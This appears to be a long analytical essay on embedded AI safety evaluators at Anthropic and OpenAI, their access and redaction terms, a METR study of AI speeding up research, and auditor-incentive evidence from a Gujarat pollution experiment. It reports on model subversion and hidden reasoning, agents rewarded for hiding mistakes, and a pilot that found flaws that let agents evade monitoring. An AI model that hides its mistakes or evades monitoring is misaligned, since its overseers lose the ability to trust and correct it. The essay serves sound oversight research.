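According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators inside the company can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and deploy it, and talk to the staff involved, which should add to what a pre-release test shows. For example, an assessor who worked alongside OpenAI's staff might have heard about the warnings that preceded the Hugging Face attack, whereas one who tested a nearly finished model for two weeks probably wouldn't have.

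### The argument over who controls the reports

As late as October 5, three weeks after the pledges, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to their rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

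Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it kept the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

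Much of Reuters' account is compatible with these replies. Anthropic was describing its "current" conversations, and one of Reuters' sources said the company's position had softened by October 8. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text, but a company that defines "confidential" broadly, as OpenAI's 2025 contract did, can control much of a report through redactions.

### Anthropic's place for METR

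Anthropic announced its terms on October 15. Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

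Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. The exclusion of architecture could matter most, because in the spring METR's confidence in monitoring rested on model designs that force long reasoning into writing. If METR can't examine the architecture of Anthropic's next model, it may have to take the company's word that the design still does this.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can say publicly what kind of information was removed and whether it agrees with the removal. If METR found that a monitoring system misses some agent actions and Anthropic redacted the details, METR could still tell readers that the gap exists and that it considers the redaction excessive. This is a large improvement on METR's October review, over which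 Anthropic held a veto.

Six people can examine only part of a company that trains several models a year. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that banks get teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell's firm sells security services, but his concern is reasonable. METR may also struggle to send more people. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that it has had trouble hiring enough researchers, even with plenty of money.

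The bank comparison also leaves out the examiners' legal authority. METR works at Anthropic by invitation, and there seems to be no public statement of how long it may stay or when Anthropic could ask it to leave.

### The lower tiers

Anthropic is creating three tiers of access:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
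- In the highest tier, they have access like an employee's and similar publication rights. METR is the only evaluator there.

SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. At that tier, Anthropic can decide whether the public reads SecureBio's opinion, on a subject where Anthropic has already made an embarrassing mistake by leaving contractors' chats unfiltered. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after this review, which gives SecureBio a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic, even if neither intends it.

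On September 18, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty will evaluate and red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Accenture will also do similar work for other AI developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

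Accenture's independence is doubtful. Anthropic says that pooled or government money should fund such work in the long run, but it pays Accenture directly. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, points out that the two companies also have a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025.

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". By their definition, an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with AI developers, which seems to rule out Accenture.

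The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, which describes the letter, also reports that some critics question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. They include David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. METR refuses money from AI companies, but this addresses only part of the criticism.

Faculty's access is uncertain too. In September Anthropic said embedded evaluators would have access "comparable to an employee's". In October it said its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. It was also in talks to add Hugging Face as an evaluator.

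### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. It said they would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. ITPro reports that these include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. The assessments focus on models during training and internal use.

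Apollo has the most detailed public terms. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months and examine four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert work against its developers' intentions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the claims:

1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
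4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The second and third claims depend partly on the fourth, because a clean record in tests and internal use would be much less reassuring if a model could plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning. Apollo will start with selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, records of changes to training, and behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. It will publish one report on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and detectability.

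METR plans two assessments. The first looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run, and choose its own priorities within the agreed limits. The second would test OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, but in November METR and OpenAI had only a preliminary agreement on it.

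Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in a model's training. Mother Jones reports that Transluce can work only with models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

Goodfire, a research company, studies models' internal activity to learn how they produce answers. It will help OpenAI monitor training runs and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. That seems right, because Goodfire's task is closer to helping OpenAI than to judging it, although the work may make OpenAI's models safer. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

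The table sets out the known terms of both programmes. "Unclear" means that the public accounts don't settle the point.

| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Faculty at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the assessor | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
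| Pay | None; uses its own funds | Unclear | Anthropic pays Accenture | Unclear | None | Unclear | Unclear |
| Staff | Six | Unclear | Unclear | Six | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Duration | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; investment planned over five years | Four months | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Systems seen | About the same as Anthropic's risk teams, without architecture or customer data | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Less than METR; details unsettled | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Samples from one training run | Approved models and safety documents | Model internals during training; full extent unclear |
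| Interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Unclear | Promised in general terms | Approved staff; others only after telling OpenAI | Unclear | Approved researchers | Unclear |
| Developer's veto | No | Yes | Apparently, as a new evaluator | No general veto, but limits on using what staff say | OpenAI says it seeks none over full reports | As for METR | As for METR |
| Redactions | Narrow categories; METR may contest them publicly | Anthropic approves the whole report | Unclear | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo may explain the effect | Confidential information; OpenAI says assessors may disclose major cuts | As for METR | As for METR |

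### Is this access like an employee's?

Most criticism of OpenAI's programme is about whether assessors can talk to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. She asked readers to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

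OpenAI also approves individual members of the assessment teams in many cases, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Under Apollo's terms, the company may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer notices that one training exercise rewards agents for hiding their mistakes. She approaches a member of Apollo's staff, but she isn't on Apollo's list of approved contacts, so Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can talk in any detail. If OpenAI lets them talk, Apollo still can't publish what she said unless it confirms the problem independently or OpenAI provides a formal statement, which the agreement calls an attestation. Confirming the problem might require training records that OpenAI doesn't want to share. If OpenAI also declines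 to make a statement, Apollo can report that refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

There is a good argument for attestations, since one employee's remark may be mistaken and a formal statement, unlike an anonymous comment, puts the company on record. But the process gives OpenAI several chances to slow an inquiry, and the engineer has to identify herself to her employer at the first step. At Anthropic, she could apparently tell METR directly, and METR could then publish the finding unless the information fell into a protected category.

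OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the assessors were getting deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the claims they are examining.

Ahmad may be right that this access is enough for useful research. Apollo doesn't need every internal message to study training incentives, and its terms are much better than the "Supplier" wording of 2025. But her reply doesn't show that the access is like an employee's, which is what Altman promised. The lack of industry standards is a weak excuse, because Altman chose that standard himself. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that AI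 companies signed in September, and that it did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

Anthropic also falls short of its pledge, though by less. METR's position comes close to what Amodei described, but he spoke of evaluators in general, and SecureBio cannot publish without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic can reasonably argue for building trust with new firms gradually, but a graded system lets it decide which evaluators become fully independent after reading their early work.

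### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 8, while OpenAI was still negotiating its agreements, three safety and alignment researchers it had dismissed the week before published a letter to its safety leadership. They were Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. All three asked OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor its models and support open discussion between internal and external researchers.

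Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

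Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang did not report a similar explanation for her dismissal. She warned that colleagues would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside groups.

OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the company accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said its investigation had also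 found a significant breach of trust that the letter did not mention. It declined to give details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

Both sides' accounts suggest that contact with outside assessors played some part, but the two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules and whether this was the true reason. OpenAI has published no evidence of a breach, and two of the researchers rely on their own accounts of what the company told them, so outsiders can't settle the matter from this evidence.

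Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR, but about five weeks later OpenAI signed an agreement with METR. The dismissals may still affect the embedded programme, because an assessor depends on employees to mention problems unprompted. A list of approved contacts might reassure some employees by showing who has permission to talk. But Korbak says he had permission, and employees who know his story may prefer to say nothing.

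### What METR asked for

METR published proposals for assessing the risk of losing control of AI on October 14, the day before Anthropic announced its programme. METR recommends three kinds of assessment:

- An alignment assessment would analyse incidents inside the company and ask whether training might be hiding evidence of worse misalignment.
- A control assessment would ask whether the company's agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
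- An assessment of AI research and development would measure how much AI is speeding up the growth of the company's own capabilities.

The third assessment affects how long the results of the other two remain useful. If models improve twice as fast, a reassuring result about their alignment or the company's monitoring may go out of date in half the time.

METR also asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, it said outsiders should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions has. Mother Jones reports that this access includes training code and the company's simulation tools.

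The proposals extend a plan METR published in July, after the Hugging Face attack. Under that plan, as The Decoder describes it, investigators would ask whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular parts of its training caused the behaviour. To answer these questions, investigators would need more than transcripts. They would have to run the model again under new conditions and examine how the company trained it.

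Anthropic's terms for METR come closer to these requests. Staff can talk to METR as they would to colleagues, and METR can explain redactions and limits on its access in its reports. But METR can't study the architecture, and it is unclear whether its interviews are private in the way it wants. Neither company has publicly committed to a deadline for letting METR publish, and delays matter because a model may be out of date within months.

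OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's alignment assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed. METR will study samples from one training run, so it could miss a problem that arose in another run or in everyday use of agents inside the company. The monitoring assessment would cover some of the questions about control. The largest gap is that none of the tasks announced for the four assessors is to measure how much AI is speeding up OpenAI's research. This is one of the most important questions an outsider could examine there, because OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028.

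### A pilot inside OpenAI

Neither programme seems to have published a report of its own by the start of December 2026. If Apollo began work when OpenAI announced the agreements, its four months will end around mid-March 2027. An earlier exercise does have results. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI from July 21 to August 11 to attack the system that monitors the company's agents.

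CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two evaluators had what their organisations called "a deep level of access", including to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the OpenAI laptops they used never left the building. The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities, some of which could have let agents avoid monitoring or security restrictions.

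OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting the safeguards it actually uses, and that the findings had helped it strengthen those safeguards. Because the flaws were new, the researchers probably prompted at least some of these repairs. But METR and Redwood haven't verified the patches, and OpenAI was already expanding the monitoring system while they tested it.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, published on October 22. The company could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not disclose where it had done so. They expected more transparency in future. Apollo's right to explain the effect of redactions suggests that OpenAI has since allowed more transparency, at least for one assessor.

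The pilot, like David Rein's earlier tests at Anthropic (listed in METR's *Updates*), suggests that a skilled person with internal access can quickly find weaknesses that a company's own staff missed. Neither tested whether embedded evaluators can judge the company as a whole, because the researchers spent their time attacking one kind of safeguard.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR's list of risk assessment exercises includes one dated August to October 2026, which is almost certainly its 11-week study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's model development. METR published the study on November 5 as a review of the automated research section of Anthropic's August risk report. NPR cited the study when it described what outside evaluators can reveal.

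METR's study began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, according to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement. He said METR interviewed researchers, saw sensitive internal data (including benchmark scores for unreleased models) and was free to reach its own conclusions. The study is therefore the best available example of what deep access to Anthropic can produce, but it does not test the October terms.

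METR's main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one measure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). More broadly, METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

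METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. It estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it, but called that figure uncertain, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. If the 80% applies to the increase in speed, then without AI's help Anthropic's models would be improving only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

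METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year. But AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. The report therefore describes people using AI to work much faster, not yet recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build more capable successors without people.

Employees' estimates are harder to interpret. Those who used Anthropic's best internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But the company's models were not improving nearly 12 times as fast. Employees may have overestimated the benefit, or something other than their work may limit progress. The figures come from informal Slack polls and interviews, and METR had already criticised Anthropic's earlier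 risk reports for relying too heavily on surveys.

Access to unreleased models clearly affected the result. METR included three that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford, who thinks the acceleration is visible only when those models are included. An assessor who tested only public products could have concluded that progress had not sped up.

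Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier, in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, so the broad finding wasn't entirely new. METR added an outside analysis of the causes. He says METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found it because they were looking for it.

Readers can check little of that analysis. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than it would like.

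McCandlish accepted that criticism but defended the redactions. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up too, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. The safety reason is plausible, but secrecy also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the missing material was dangerous. The same dispute could arise in METR's embedded work, because evidence about how a company improves its models will often be valuable to competitors. METR could then use its right to contest redactions to say that it disagreed, but readers still wouldn't have the evidence they need to decide who is right.

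It is also unclear how unwelcome the finding was to Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors may like hearing that a company develops its products twice as fast as it did a year ago. Publishing that result is weaker evidence of METR's freedom than publishing, for instance, that Anthropic had broken a safety commitment.

The study could still greatly affect Anthropic's obligations. The company's policy sets a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By the time its models reach that threshold, Anthropic plans to have made them harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development. It said in August that its models had not reached the threshold. After reading her colleagues' report and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that they already had.

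McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, covering its position under the policy and its new security measures. If Anthropic accepts Cotra's reading, the study will have helped trigger safeguards that the company had not thought were due in August. The same policy could also require a full outside review if the pace of progress has doubled and Anthropic heavily redacts a risk report.

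## What happens when the audited firm pays

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the assessors who work inside their offices, and Anthropic pays one of them, Accenture, directly. Most auditing works similarly. In many fields, including financial accounting and food safety, the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement known as auditee-pays. This gives the auditor a reason to please the firm.

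It is hard to measure how much payment by the audited firm biases reports about AI, because nobody has a correct answer to compare them with. Bias in pollution reports is easier to measure, since a second team can return to the same chimney a few days later and repeat the reading.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

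Farmers in Gujarat went to court in 1995 because factories were dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. The Gujarat High Court responded by requiring audits of highly polluting plants. Each plant in the experiment's category had to hire a private auditor to visit three times a year, measure its pollution and report to the plant and the regulator. The safeguards on paper were that the regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike off any who cheated, and that no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

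Regulators, auditors and plants agreed that the system produced unreliable information. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the sample, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the results.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in Gujarat's two largest cities that needed this kind of audit. The researchers put about half of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest, the control group, under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

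- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges re-checked a random 20% of readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

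Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-checked some control plants, where auditors did not expect it. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings in the control group falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. Under the new system, that share fell to roughly 5%.

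Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading at a plant the researchers had assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it, so more honest auditors joining the new system can't explain the change. Some false reporting continued under the new system. At those plants, 39% of particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of re-checks.

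About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. But in the original paper, the cut came mainly from water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty control plants also account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

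The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This fits how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. More accurate reports therefore changed behaviour mostly where plants expected the regulator to act on them. The reforms also did nothing about plants that avoided audits. Each year about 30% of the plants under the new system filed no report, some because they disputed that they had to.

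The experiment had 473 plants, too few to test each change separately, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. The pay may have caused this, but something else could have changed at the same time. Audit firms also became more accurate at control plants after a recent re-check, which suggests that the risk of exposure mattered by itself.

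The four changes probably also depended on one another. Auditors could have kept the higher fee and still invented the numbers if nobody had re-checked their work, and a reputation for leniency would still have won them clients if they had not been assigned to firms at random.

### A model of the auditor's choice

A simple inequality shows how the reforms fit together. An auditor gains by shading a report, meaning that she makes the news look better than it is, when

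pV > qR

Here p is the chance that the auditor loses the client by reporting bad news, and V is the value of the future work she would lose. The chance that someone exposes her for shading her findings is q, and R is what she would then lose through fines, decertification and damage to her reputation.

The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. They assume that a client's future work is worth 100,000 rupees to the auditor (V).

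| System | p | q | R (rupees) | pV | qR | Does shading pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 0.6 | 0.05 | 400,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 | Yes |
| Random assignment alone | 0.1 | 0.05 | 400,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | No |
| Fixed fee from a central fund alone | 0.6 | 0.05 | 400,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 | Yes |
| Re-checks alone | 0.6 | 0.25 | 400,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 | No |
| Assignment and fixed fee | 0.05 | 0.05 | 400,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | No |
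| All four changes | 0.05 | 0.25 | 500,000 | 5,000 | 125,000 | No |

Random assignment lowers p because the plant can't replace an auditor who reports bad news. A fixed fee does little if the plant can still choose a more lenient auditor next year. Combined with random assignment, it lowers p further because the plant can't withhold payment either. Re-checks raise q. Accuracy pay raises R because an auditor earns less if re-checks show her reports were inaccurate, even if the regulator never punishes her. Accuracy pay has no effect without re-checks, because nobody would know which auditors were accurate.

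In the model, with all four changes, a plant would need to offer the auditor a bribe of more than 120,000 rupees, the difference between qR and pV. With only assignment and a fixed fee, anything over 15,000 rupees would be enough.

Gujarat adopted something close to that weaker combination. The regulator's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012, but had to wait three years for the court's permission. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, and plants have paid a set fee. But 3ie found that, as of 2019, the regulator had still not introduced on-site re-checks and its own officials were reviewing the reports. There seems to be no published test of whether this reduced version works as well as the one in the experiment.

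Auditors can be biased without making a calculation of this kind. Max Bazerman and other researchers have argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved with a client. But audit firms in Gujarat changed their reports when their incentives changed, which suggests that incentives still matter a great deal, at least when the job is to read an instrument.

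### Company accounts and credit ratings

The best-known failure of a paid auditor is Arthur Andersen's audit of the energy company Enron. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. In the model, consulting raises V, because an auditor who upsets the client loses the consulting work as well as the audit.

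After Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. These powers raise q and R. The act also restricted the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit, which lowers V. Companies still pay their auditors, however. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Gujarat's experience suggests that this would not have been enough. Its three-year limit was already in force when auditors were falsifying reports under the old system. The limit did not stop them because an auditor who lost one client could use a reputation for leniency to find another.

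Enron is a single case, so it can't show how common the problem is. It is also hard to judge the 2002 reforms by comparing audits before and after, because Congress changed several rules at once. Narrower evidence supports some safeguards. For example, Brundage and colleagues cite research finding that financial audits improved when the lead auditor had to sign them.

Credit ratings offer a better comparison because more than one agency can rate the same company. A company that issues bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by issuers and an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The model predicts this pattern when V rises. However, the amount of business wasn't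 randomly assigned, so other differences between the companies may explain part of the gap.

A second study, by Griffin and Tang, compared two teams with different incentives at a single agency. The internal surveillance team judged the same complex bundles of debt more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades.

In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required issuers to pay in advance, so an issuer that disliked its rating could no longer refuse to pay for it. The agency could still lose future work, because the issuer could take its next bond to another agency.

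### When an honest reputation pays

Some auditors reported accurately even under Gujarat's old system. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms. Fifteen of them underreported pollution on average, but the firms ranged from unbiased to very inaccurate.

An audit firm at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, and its clients faced about 22% fewer costly penalties. There were only 17 firms, so the difference in pay could be due to chance. The researchers' best explanation is that relatively clean plants hired honest auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide. The regulator's head said the agency knew which auditors were good.

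A reputation for honesty can therefore bring an auditor work, which offsets some of the loss from offending a client. An AI developer that is confident in its safeguards might likewise choose a strict assessor. But in Gujarat, auditors' reputations mostly sorted plants into those that wanted an honest report and those that didn't, and the average report remained badly wrong. A developer with something to hide could choose a more lenient assessor, or none.

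The threat of a heavy penalty isn't always enough either. Andersen had one of the most valuable reputations in accounting, and the Enron scandal put the firm out of the audit business. If its partners thought exposure unlikely, even a ruinous R would have done little to deter them. Gujarat's auditors also risked losing their certification, but they routinely filed false reports because nobody checked their work. A study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which Duflo and colleagues cite, found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

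### Access instead of fees

Even an assessor that takes no fee from an AI developer depends on it for access to unreleased models, which the developer can withdraw. METR has acknowledged that this dependence affected its assessment of four developers.

In the model, V can include the value of access as well as fees. Suppose access to a developer's next few models is worth $3 million to a nonprofit assessor in research, influence and donations. If the nonprofit thinks a harsh report has a 10% chance of ending that access, pV is $300,000. If a shaded report has a 2% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the nonprofit $10 million in lost support, qR is $200,000. On these invented figures, the nonprofit gains by shading its report even though it charges nothing. If it also expected $500,000 in future fees, pV would rise to $350,000, so refusing payment would reduce the expected loss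 from a harsh report by only a seventh.

Refusing fees still helps, especially for a small firm that gains little from access besides the fees. But in this example, guaranteed access would help much more. If the developer had to keep admitting the assessor for two years whatever the assessor reported, p might fall to 2% and pV to $60,000, and the assessor would do better to report honestly.

An assessor shading an AI assessment might describe a weakness as "moderate" when it thinks the weakness is serious, or decide not to contest a redaction. It would rarely invent a number. Nobody can prove such choices dishonest in the way the engineers could by taking a second pollution reading, so q may be close to zero for judgements even if it is high for test scores. The inequality leaves out the assessor's own standards, which matter a great deal when q is that low.

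### Where assessors' money comes from

METR depends on developers' money less than most assessors do. It refuses fees from developers and donations from their employees, though it uses their models free of charge. In 2026 it announced $71 million in commitments, more than five times the $13.6 million in contributions that CNBC (2026) reports for all of 2024. METR could therefore lose any single developer's goodwill without running out of money soon. Donations can create a different bias, however. If donors give because they fear AI, alarming results may bring an assessor more money than reassuring ones.

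Other assessors have raised money from investors. Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models do industry-specific work, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 that year. Irregular raised $80 million in 2025. Investors' money can help a young firm turn down a bad client for a while, but investors expect sales to grow. If developers are its main customers, the firm will later face the same pressure to keep them happy, and that pressure may be stronger.

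As a safeguard, other industries often cap the share of an auditor's annual fees that can come from one client, typically at 10% or 15%. AI assessors would struggle to meet that limit because there are so few frontier developers. A firm whose only income was equal payments from developers would need at least seven of them to keep each below 15%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the cap may have to be higher for AI, or that assessors could earn money from other customers and other kinds of work.

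Other work makes an assessor less dependent on the firm it audits only if the assessor sells that work to someone else. Accenture has a large business apart from its evaluation of Anthropic, but a critical report could also put the two companies' joint business group at risk. Gujarat's audit firms had a similar conflict because they also sold environmental consulting. Plants that hired consultants paid them about 34,000 rupees on average, more than the price of an audit.

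An assessor who owns shares in a developer has a financial stake in it even if her employer takes no money from it. Many people with the right skills once worked at an AI company and still own shares in it, which they may be unable to sell when they want to if the company is private. Suppose a former employee holds shares worth $2 million and leads an assessment that could delay a major release. If the delay would cut the company's value by 5%, an honest report that caused the delay would cost her $100,000. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

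People also move between developers and assessors, and an assessor who hopes for a job at a developer may go easy on it. Cooling-off periods, which make people wait before they make such a move, are standard in finance. In AI, a long wait would keep out some of the few people who understand how companies train these models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could instead work on narrow technical parts of an audit, under a lead auditor with no such ties.

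### Funds, levies and assigned assessors

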